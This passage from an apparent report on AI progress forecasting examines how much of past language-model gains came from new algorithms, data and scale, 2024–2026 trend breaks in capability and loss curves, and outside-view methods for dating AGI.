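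This approach tends to measure *catch-up* progress, the fall in the resources needed to match what an earlier model could do. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, reports gains of 60-fold or 16-fold a year, depending on how the data are summarized. Its author's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. Catch-up can be much faster than progress at the frontier because distillation helps only with catch-up.

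Epoch AI's best guess in 2026 was about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to 50-fold. This is higher than the threefold estimate partly because it covers all stages of training, including reinforcement learning (RL), rather than pretraining alone. A simple comparison supports a rate of at least a few times a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a two- to fivefold gain a year.

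The review also points out a problem with its own estimate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Yet the two models are quite similar in design. If new ideas contributed that much, researchers should be able to say which ones.

### Testing the ideas one at a time

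Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used experiments to try to account for the 22,000-fold gain. They began with *ablations*, which remove or replace one part of a design to see how much worse it gets. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, reverted one component at a time to an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

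Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function, a simple operation inside each layer, gave a 1.17-fold gain, and a better way of representing word order gave a 1.44-fold gain. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network at a manageable size. The AdamW optimizer, which adjusts parameters during training, gave a 1.67-fold gain over a simpler optimizer. Changing the schedule for how fast the model learns made less than 5 per cent difference.

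The improvements also overlapped. When the researchers reverted four components together to approximate an early transformer, the modern versions improved on it by a factor of 1.33, far below the 3.55 they got by multiplying the separate results. They compare reverting one component at a time to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine may work worse there than it did in a Model T, so the test can exaggerate how much better the modern engine is.

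Even including the switch from the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time, the tested changes gave a combined 7.9-fold gain at this small scale. Gundlach and his co-authors then multiplied this by rough estimates from other studies for ideas they hadn't tested: 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The product was about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

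### Two changes that gained value with scale

The ablations would miss most of an idea's value if that value appeared only in larger models. Many algorithms outside AI have an advantage that grows with the size of the problem. To sort a list of n items, a simple method takes about n² steps and a better one takes about n × log₂ n. The better method is 100 times faster for a thousand items and 50,000 times faster for a million.

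To check for this, Gundlach's team trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. They tuned each family separately and fitted a scaling law to its best results. In these fits, the part of the loss above a floor of 1.9 was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for transformers, so an LSTM needs about 24 times more compute to match the improvement that a transformer gets from 10 times more. The transformer's compute advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in its compute.

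The advantage was 7.9 at the high loss the team used for the ablations and 29 at a lower loss. (Epoch AI cites 6.3 and 26, which come from an earlier version of the paper.) At the compute levels typical of 2017, the fitted curves imply a gain of about 77. By contrast, the early-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so the small improvements since 2017 shifted the transformer's curve but barely changed its slope.

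The other scale-dependent change was the Chinchilla study's correction to the scaling recipe of Kaplan and colleagues. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any extra compute on bigger models, while the Chinchilla study recommended increasing model size and training text about equally. For a run of 10²² FLOP, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use give 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens under the Kaplan recipe, and 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens under the Chinchilla recipe. The smaller model has the lower loss. By their formula, the gain from changing recipes is 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4 at 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. These gains apply only if developers had followed the Kaplan recipe, which is unclear for many models.

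At the scale of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the researchers' reconstruction looks like this:

| Source of the gain since the LSTM | Gain | Share of total log gain |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Switch from Kaplan to Chinchilla recipe | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

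The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. On this reconstruction, the two scale-dependent changes, a new architecture and a correction to a training recipe, account for 88 per cent of a decade's algorithmic progress in pretraining.

In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain at only 7.2, though with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. They assumed that switching to a transformer lowers loss by a fixed percentage, so their estimate was almost the same at 10²² FLOP (6.6) as at 10²⁵ (7.2). If the true advantage grew as developers scaled up, they would have attributed much of that growth to the steady annual trend.

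### How much rests on extrapolation

The reconstruction's main weakness is that its experiments were far smaller than the models it is meant to explain. The largest LSTM runs used only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the 2023 figures are for runs about 100,000 times larger. The paper's earlier version extended the curves to about 10²³ FLOP, which Epoch AI called a heroic extrapolation. No one has trained an LSTM near that scale to see whether the curve continues.

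A small error in the slopes makes a big difference when they are extrapolated this far. When Gundlach's team changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, while holding fixed the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM's slope may also understate how well LSTMs can scale, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well and nobody has put similar effort into large LSTMs.

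The total of 3,360 is smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and the researchers think better data, small untested ideas or errors in the exponents could explain the gap. Both totals are so uncertain that their rough agreement is weak evidence for either. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is stronger, because the growth appears within the range of the experiments. Gundlach and his co-authors also cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol that found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs in speech models.

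The reconstruction may even understate the role of scale, because it treats mixture-of-experts as a gain of a factor of 2 at every size. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites later papers that found larger gains, which kept growing with compute. One estimated a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP, and another a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP.

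### How the baseline changes the rate

When the gain from an idea grows with scale, researchers can measure rapid algorithmic progress in years when nobody has a new idea. Suppose a company adopts a transformer with mixture-of-experts and trains a larger version every year without changing anything else. Gundlach's team calculated that its gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63 per cent a year, or more than elevenfold in five years. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the gain would stay at a factor of 2, so algorithmic progress would be zero.

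Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first compares the company's models with how an LSTM would perform at the same scale, and that gap keeps widening. But the company can't use the 63 per cent figure to predict how much its next model will gain from new methods, because it adopted the transformer years ago and has no new method to adopt.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses an extreme case to show how the residual goes wrong. Replace the earlier equation with

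$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

so that better methods help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. Let A stay at 100 while T rises from 10 to 100. Capability rises from 100 to 10,000, and a researcher who divides it by T finds that the methods have become ten times better, though they haven't changed at all. If T stays at 10 instead, raising A from 100 to 1,000 does nothing for capability.

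Real methods are less extreme, but a developer with a fixed amount of compute would still have seen much slower progress than the frontier did. Using figures from the earlier version of Gundlach's paper, Forethought compares a developer who kept up with the growth in compute between 2017 and 2025 with one who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The first developer's algorithmic efficiency grew about 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months, while the second's grew about 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Most of the second developer's gain came from the transformer, so a developer who already had the transformer would have gained far less.

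The difference is even larger for very small runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and his co-authors estimate that algorithms may have improved only about twentyfold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in chips over ten years under Moore's law. Developers who were already spending the most on compute gained the most from new ideas.

### The contribution of better data

These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of training data. Gundlach's team trained all its models on the same text and compared their loss on it, so it could not measure how much a better dataset helps. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that data accounts for a large part of what people call algorithmic progress. It claims that few purely algorithmic changes had a massive effect over the preceding three years, and that the main one was RL on problems with checkable answers, which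 depends on good problem sets.

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment that compares the two directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public dataset to represent the state of the art. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The oldest dataset contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The newest contains pages that a trained classifier selected from the whole web to improve a model's performance. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text.

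At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one was worth a 12.0-fold increase in compute, or about 51 per cent a year. Switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one was worth a 3.7-fold increase, or about 24 per cent a year. Adopting both together was worth about a 15-fold increase over the six years, or 57 per cent a year. As in Gundlach's ablations, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains, which would have been 44-fold.

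The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because Patel and Han's earliest recipe is already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest change in Gundlach's reconstruction. Both studies found that later changes to the transformer made small models only a few times more efficient. Patel and Han also found that better data helped more than those changes, at least on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

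It is less clear whether better training data did more in large models. A small model has little capacity, so its developers gain a lot by removing poor text. A large model can learn from much more text, and strict filtering may leave it with too little. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. The benchmarks also favour certain kinds of text. One dataset from the middle of the period did worse than the 2019 one, and Patel and Han suggest that its patents, computer code and legal opinions were little help with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

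The factor of 3.7 also leaves out what Patel and Han consider the main value of model research, which was making larger training runs possible. Their examples include mixture-of-experts and FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of the transformer on a chip.

A rougher estimate for a complete system gives a similar result. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Nanochat, a small open-source project, can train a model that matches it on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests for about $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from software that uses the chips more efficiently. The split is a guess that fits the total, but it shows how costs could fall this much without any single dramatic idea.

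### Few large ideas and a smooth trend

Some past progress came in large steps, and some was gradual. Improvements in model design seem to have been very uneven, with the transformer by far the largest in pretraining. Ho and colleagues found some evidence of this when they tested for changes in the rate of progress at the start of different years. The change was pronounced only for 2017, the year the transformer appeared, though their test was too weak to rule out smaller changes at other times. Reasoning models may be another large step. Epoch AI puts their early gain at about tenfold on difficult science and mathematics tests. Forethought thinks this gain also depends on scale, because RL has nothing to reinforce if a model is too weak to solve any of the problems. Data improved more steadily, through better ways to collect and filter text.

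A few large ideas can still produce a smooth trend. A single paper introduced the transformer, but its advantage over the LSTM grew for years as companies built larger models. Since compute rose fairly steadily, so did the measured gain. A forecaster who saw only the trend could easily conclude that laboratories were finding new ideas at a steady rate.

For the same reason, nobody can divide the credit cleanly between ideas and scale. Suppose an idea has a gain of 8 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 350 at 10²², roughly as Gundlach's team estimates for the transformer. Measured in the compute that the old design would need, the possible outcomes are:

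| Training compute | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1 | 8 |
| 10²² FLOP | 1 million | 350 million |

If developers adopt the new design before scaling up, the idea seems to contribute a factor of 8 and the extra compute a factor of about 44 million. If they scale up first, compute contributes a factor of 1 million and the idea 350. The two orders differ by a factor of about 44, which exists only because developers did both. Ho and colleagues handled this by averaging over the possible orders, a method from game theory called the Shapley value, and credited compute with 60 to 95 per cent of the gains in performance. This is a reasonable way to divide credit, but a forecaster can't use it to work out what would have happened with less compute or fewer ideas.

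A forecast like Cotra's, which multiplies separate trends for compute and ideas, assumes that either trend could continue without the other. If most past gains came from scale-dependent ideas, a shortage of chips or power would slow algorithmic progress too, even if researchers kept working at the same pace. If the transformer accounts for most of the measured progress, the smoothness of the trend is very little help in predicting when researchers will find a comparable advance.

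## Do recent measurements show a shift from scale to ideas?

Many AI researchers doubt that scaling up current approaches will produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. In a survey of 475 people published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76 per cent thought this was unlikely or very unlikely. Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that major companies were turning to reasoning models instead.

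The survey question was about a distant goal, and scaling could bring large gains for years without reaching it. Caputo's claim was about whether bigger pretraining runs still produced worthwhile gains at the time, which is easier to check.

### The argument from finite data

The usual reason to expect a wall is that developers will run out of text. Under the Chinchilla recipe, larger models need more text. At 20 tokens per parameter and the usual six operations per parameter per token,

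$$C = 6 \times \frac{D}{20} \times D = 0.3\,D^2$$

where C is training compute and D is the number of tokens. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, and a run a hundred times larger needs ten times as much text. Suppose the usable stock of public text is 300 trillion tokens, which is within the range of published estimates. It would then support a run of about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models may do better with more text per active parameter, and at 60 tokens the limit falls to 9 × 10²⁷.

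A developer that used 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 and increased its compute 3.6-fold a year, the recent rate for the largest runs, would reach these limits in roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years. Good text would run out sooner, although developers can repeat text or have models write more. So the argument is a reason to expect trouble around 2030, but not a reason to think pretraining had already stalled in early 2025.

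### The 2024 break in capability trends

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch AI finds that since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models. This is a *trend break*, a lasting change in the slope of a measured trend.

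The first reasoning models also started from a higher level. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, when the best model without long reasoning scored 135.2. At 6 points a year, that lead equals about 15 months of progress. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow a cleaner comparison, because the company built its reasoning model R1 from the same pretrained model as V3. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1 scored 139.7 a month later.

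Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether the break appears elsewhere. It uses the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual tasks. For the mathematics index, the researchers estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. The chance of a correct answer is

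$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance.

The researchers then compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured its error in predicting the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated. This method penalises curves that describe the past well but forecast poorly. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly so that a faster schedule of releases would not look like faster progress.

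Progress sped up on three of the four measures. Across these three, the best forecasts came from separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. *METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons for recent models double about every 3.5 months, compared with every seven months in METR's original estimate, so annual growth rose from 3.3-fold to about tenfold.

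A single straight line fitted the WeirdML data best, with no break. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and cannot use outside tools, and recent RL training has not concentrated on that kind of work. But only about a year of the data predates the reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did speed up cover mostly programming and mathematics, where RL works well because a computer can check the answers. The break may be much smaller in work that is harder to grade.

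The study also can't show that progress changed at one moment, because several smoothly accelerating curves forecast individual measures about as well as the two lines did. Within a few months, developers also used more RL, let models write out their reasoning, and used more compute on each answer. Epoch AI's split between reasoning and other models combines the effects of all three changes.

### Higher capability at the same loss

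Pretraining loss helps to show where the 2024 gains came from. When Anthropic published its own loss curve in December 2026, it also placed OpenAI's models on an internal version of the ECI. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
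| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a similar but smaller gain, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly identical losses.

GPT-4.5 is evidence that larger pretraining runs still brought gains in early 2025. It was a larger model without long reasoning, and it scored 10 points above GPT-4o with a lower loss. But OpenAI had found a new method that brought larger gains, which supports only the claim that new methods had become a better investment than scale.

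Not all 22 points should be credited to an idea, though, because training models to reason with RL was a new method that developers then scaled up. Suppose a company first uses 1 per cent as much compute for RL as for pretraining, then raises RL compute to match pretraining. Its RL compute has grown a hundredfold, but its total training compute has only about doubled. A forecaster who watches total compute will see little change and credit most of the improvement to better methods.

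That kind of growth can happen only once. When RL already takes half of the training compute, it can double only one more time unless the total grows, and only if the company drops pretraining altogether. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, thinks RL's share may already be too high to double again. If so, part of the steeper trend since 2024 came from this one-time growth, and continuing it at the same slope will require larger total budgets or further ideas.

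### The 2026 break in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that had started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. For METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

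The speed-up is surprising because scaling laws predict a slowdown if a developer keeps the same methods and increases compute by the same factor every year. Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that loss follows a power law, which is a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic. In the illustrative law used earlier, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.41, the next by 0.33 and the one after that by 0.26. For loss to fall seven times as steeply, effective compute would have to double more than seven times as often. If it had been doubling once a year, it would have to grow by a factor of more than 128 a year.

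Nobody outside OpenAI can work out the actual increase in effective compute, because it depends on the scaling law for this test text, especially the floor, which is the lowest loss any model could reach. The table shows how much more effective compute a developer would need to go from a loss of 0.90 to 0.76 under different assumptions.

| Assumed floor | Increase needed if the exponent is 0.1 | Increase needed if the exponent is 0.05 |
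|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 times | 29 times |
| 0.3 | 14 times | 203 times |
| 0.5 | 74 times | about 5,500 times |

One larger run or a few good ideas could account for a fivefold increase, but an increase of several thousandfold in a year would be unlike anything in the earlier record.

The ratio of seven also depends on how slow the first period was. GPT-4.5 reached a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, but OpenAI then went back to releasing models with a higher loss. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.5, from April 2026, was at about GPT-4.5's level. If the periods are divided at GPT-4.5 and the 0.76 model is dated to September 2026, loss fell by about 0.017 per year before GPT-4.5 and 0.076 per year after it, a ratio of a little over four. METR's own range is 4 to 10, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Loss has clearly fallen faster,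 but how much faster is uncertain.

Measures of capability did not speed up nearly as much. The best ECI score rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, about 15 points a year, which is close to the trend since 2024. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The rate from June to November was roughly double the old one, but that estimate rests on a single model. The speedups in ECI and loss need not match, because the two measure different things. RL also takes place after pretraining, so the full benefit of a better pretrained model may not appear for some months.

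### Five explanations for the faster fall

Several things could have caused the 2026 break, and they differ in what they predict:

| Explanation | Loss plotted against training compute | Pace in 2027 | Other laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ideas | Lower loss at the same compute | Fast only if more ideas follow | Speed up when they find or copy the ideas |
| AI help with research | Lower loss at the same compute | Stays fast or gets faster | Speed up once they have similar AI tools |
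| Larger runs | New models stay on the old curve, further along | Slows when spending growth slows | Depends on each company's budget |
| Delayed work arriving together | Lower loss and more compute, in one burst | Falls back towards the long-run average | No reason to speed up at the same time |
| Measurement artefact | Break disappears on other test text | No reliable prediction | Break absent on their own test text |

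OpenAI plotted loss by date, and Raschka wrote that he would love to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. That plot would be the most useful evidence, because a chart by date doesn't distinguish an idea with a compute-equivalent gain of 4 from a training run that used four times the compute.

AI help with research is an obvious possible cause, because AI agents became much better at programming during the same period. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines such help at Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. At OpenAI, however, AI help is a more plausible cause of the later part of the decline than of its beginning. dprkay guesses that a better pretraining method takes three to six months longer to show up in released models than a better method for later training. If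 so, methods that lowered the loss of a model released in February 2026 must have been ready by the autumn of 2025, when agents were considerably weaker. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of basic advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests that he did not think it had already happened.

The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a less exciting explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding ordinary improvements. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, once OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, it could apply all the accumulated improvements and then train larger models on chips it already had. These chips were a *compute overhang*, meaning computing power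 already built that a new idea can use immediately. Outside estimates suggest the largest training runs last three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 were long enough for a larger run.

gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis. It fits the date of the break and explains why the earlier period was so flat. But the evidence for it is a public remark by an executive and a widely shared belief about OpenAI's difficulties, and gw does not claim that it is definitely true. It also combines ideas with scale. If it is correct, the ideas arrived fairly steadily between 2024 and 2026, and the loss curve recorded only when OpenAI used them.

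A measurement artefact could account for part of the break. Don't Worry About the Vase suggests that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If one tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and another splits it into 950, two models that predict the whole file equally well, with a total loss of 900, would have losses per token of 0.90 and about 0.95. The second model would look worse only because the same total is divided by fewer tokens. Such a change in 2024 could have hidden some real progress and made the earlier slope too flat, but it could not have produced a steep fall two years later unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

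The test text is also small and narrow. OpenAI acknowledges that it held out only a small amount of data, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but does not rule it out. Since the text is all code, a developer could lower this loss by training on more code, without making the model much better at predicting anything else. Raschka cites choosing how much code to use as an example of the unglamorous work that could still improve pretraining. Such a change would count as an idea and would be useful for programming, but the chart would exaggerate its effect on pretraining as a whole. Repeating the measurements on books, scientific papers and conversations would help show whether the gains extend beyond code.

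### What Anthropic's figures add

Anthropic's loss curve falls from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. According to Faisal, Kaplan notes that the heights of the two companies' curves can't be compared because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Only the shapes of the curves can be compared, and a difference in shape could still come from the text each company chose.

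Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is less than five times the compute used for GPT-4 in 2023, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Three years of growth at 3.6-fold a year, the rate for the largest training runs, would have meant about 47 times as much. Yet the Claude models that Epoch AI scored between February and July 2026 range from 152 to 162, compared with 126 for GPT-4. Better methods and data must have contributed a great deal to that gain, even if larger runs elsewhere also contributed.

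The figure covers most models, but not necessarily the strongest. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum user Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute. He guesses about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5. He also takes the loss of a smaller model, Opus 5.5, as a sign of new pretraining methods with a compute-equivalent gain of about 3. He derived this gain from the published curve and his assumptions about the models' size, so it is not independent evidence for new ideas.

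Nesov suspects that both companies also use *continued pretraining*, in which a developer trains an existing model on more text and releases it again. Several points on a loss curve may then come from successive stages of one long run. If so, the 13 models in OpenAI's series came from fewer than 13 separate attempts, and a steep series of points may result from one decision to keep training.

Capability trends also differ by company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist finds that the 2024 break in the ECI was a break in OpenAI's models. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled, which took it past its rivals, so its trend became the industry's trend. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. Epoch AI's published scores are roughly consistent with this. Anthropic's best score rose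 from 126.5 in February 2024 to 150.0 in November 2025, or about 13 points a year, and then to 174 in November 2026, or about 25 points a year.

nostalgebraist asks why the Anthropic break should not simply be the effect of large-scale RL, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. Nobody credited AI agents with the 2024 speed-up, because agents were too weak then. If the same method caused both breaks, each company got one acceleration from one idea, and the industry as a whole did not speed up twice. This would also mean that the next acceleration has to come from something else.

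However, the two breaks closest in time, at Anthropic and OpenAI, suggest a common cause. Anthropic's capability trend steepened in late 2025, and OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in February 2026. Better coding agents or a new generation of chips, for example, could have affected both companies at about the same time. With only two companies and a handful of models, it is also quite possible that the timing is a coincidence.

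Even the shape of Anthropic's break is uncertain. METR fitted the company's scores with a trend whose slope doubles. dprkay redrew the chart and found that the data also fit a jump when the larger Mythos models appeared, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Under this fit, a bigger model explains some of the improvement, so faster research explains less. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but dprkay was unsure whether this rules out a single jump in model size. dprkay also does not rule out noise, because the error bars are large.

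### How the explanations change a forecast

The measurements are good evidence that the 2024 gains did not come from larger pretraining runs. They are much weaker evidence about 2026, because OpenAI has not published the compute behind its loss figures. They still count against the view that pretraining had permanently stopped producing gains by early 2025, and Anthropic's compute disclosure counts against the view that frontier models improve only as fast as training runs grow.

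For a forecaster, the remaining uncertainty is large. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. Starting from 0.76 in September 2026, the date depends on which past rate continues:

| Assumption about loss | Fall per year | Loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| The 2026 pace continues | 0.156 | Early 2027 |
| Progress returns to its average since GPT-4 | 0.043 | 2028 |
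| Progress returns to the pace of 2022 to 2025 | 0.022 | 2029 to 2030 |

If AI help caused the break, progress may be even faster than the first row projects. If gw is right about delayed work, the second row is the better guide, because it spreads the burst over the years in which OpenAI's researchers made the improvements. The first two rows diverge within months, so OpenAI's next few models will help show which is more accurate. Even then, a fast fall in 2027 could mean that AI was finding new methods or that OpenAI had paid for much larger runs, and we would need training compute figures to tell which.

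## Can anyone forecast when a new idea will arrive?

A compute trend can't predict when a discovery will happen, so a few forecasters have used the history of research instead. They count past discoveries, or the years researchers have searched for something without success, and estimate how much longer the search is likely to take. These methods don't require an estimate of the brain's computing power, and they give much later and much more uncertain dates than Cotra's model.

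### Counting insights

The Median Group, a research group, compiled a list of major technical insights in the history of AI, including only advances that improve what AI can do without more resources. According to Epoch AI's review of AI forecasts, the group built a model from the list by counting discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, fitting a straight line to the count since 1945, and extending the line.

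The line predicts how many insights researchers will have found by a given year, but not how many they need. Users of the model can enter their own guess for the share already found. Suppose, in round numbers, that researchers had found 75 insights by 2020 and kept finding one a year. If those 75 were 90 per cent of the total, they would find the last one in about 2028. If they were half, researchers would finish in 2095, and if they were a tenth, in 2695.

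Users who don't want to guess can use a Pareto distribution, which allows for the possibility that the total is enormous. The chance that the total N exceeds some number x is

$$P(N > x) = (75 / x)^{\alpha}$$

where a smaller α makes very large totals more likely. The table shows what different values of α imply in this example, next to Epoch AI's summary of the real model (Epoch AI filled in some values in its summary by fitting a curve).

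| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, α = 1 | 12% | 29% | 52% | 2095 |
| Example, α = 0.5 | 6% | 15% | 30% | 2245 |
| Example, α = 0.25 | 3% | 8% | 17% | 3145 |
| Epoch AI's summary of the model | 4% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 |

Setting α to about 0.25 comes close to the published result, but it also assumes an 84 per cent chance that more than half of the necessary insights were still missing in 2020. The very late median therefore comes mostly from the prior. The historical list gives a rate of discovery, but a list of past insights can't show how many are left.

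The rate of new insights is doubtful too. Epoch AI notes that extending the count in a straight line is too optimistic if researchers found the easy insights first, and too pessimistic if growing investment speeds up discovery. The count also weights every insight equally, although in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues the transformer alone accounts for 72 per cent of a decade's gains in pretraining. When Epoch AI's staff weighted five forecasting models by how much they trusted each, they gave this one 3 per cent and Bio Anchors 50 per cent.

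### Years of failure as evidence

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021) forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI) without counting insights. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and who learns each year how much effort went into AI and that nobody has yet built AGI. He then asks what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by a certain date. His definition of AGI also requires it to cost no more than a human doing the same work.

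One answer comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. His *rule of succession* gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2). For AGI, each year without success takes the place of a sunrise. After the 64 years from 1956 to 2020, the chance of another year without success is 65/66. The chance of 16 more is

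$$\frac{65}{66} \times \frac{66}{67} \times \dots \times \frac{80}{81} = \frac{65}{81} \approx 0.80$$

which leaves a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejects this figure because Laplace's rule starts from an absurd position. Before any evidence comes in, it gives a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year and 91 per cent within ten years, while ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. His generalised rule lets the forecaster choose the starting chance. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, then after n years of failure the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n), and the chance of success at some point in the next m years is

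$$P = \frac{m}{N + n + m - 1}$$

With N = 2, the formula is Laplace's rule. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2 per cent, by 2036. The full rule has another setting, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Varying it within the range Davidson thinks reasonable only moves the estimate between 3.6 and 4.2 per cent.

This probability is low mainly because the starting chance is low, since 64 years of failure only reduce the annual chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. A starting chance of 1 in 50 gives a 12 per cent probability by 2036, and 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5 per cent. Davidson chose 1 in 300 by looking at the record of comparable projects. He found ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build the most informative comparison, and listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because this list leaves out failures,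 he settled on a more cautious 25 per cent chance of success within a century, which corresponds to 1 in 300 a year. He considered all of these arguments fairly weak.

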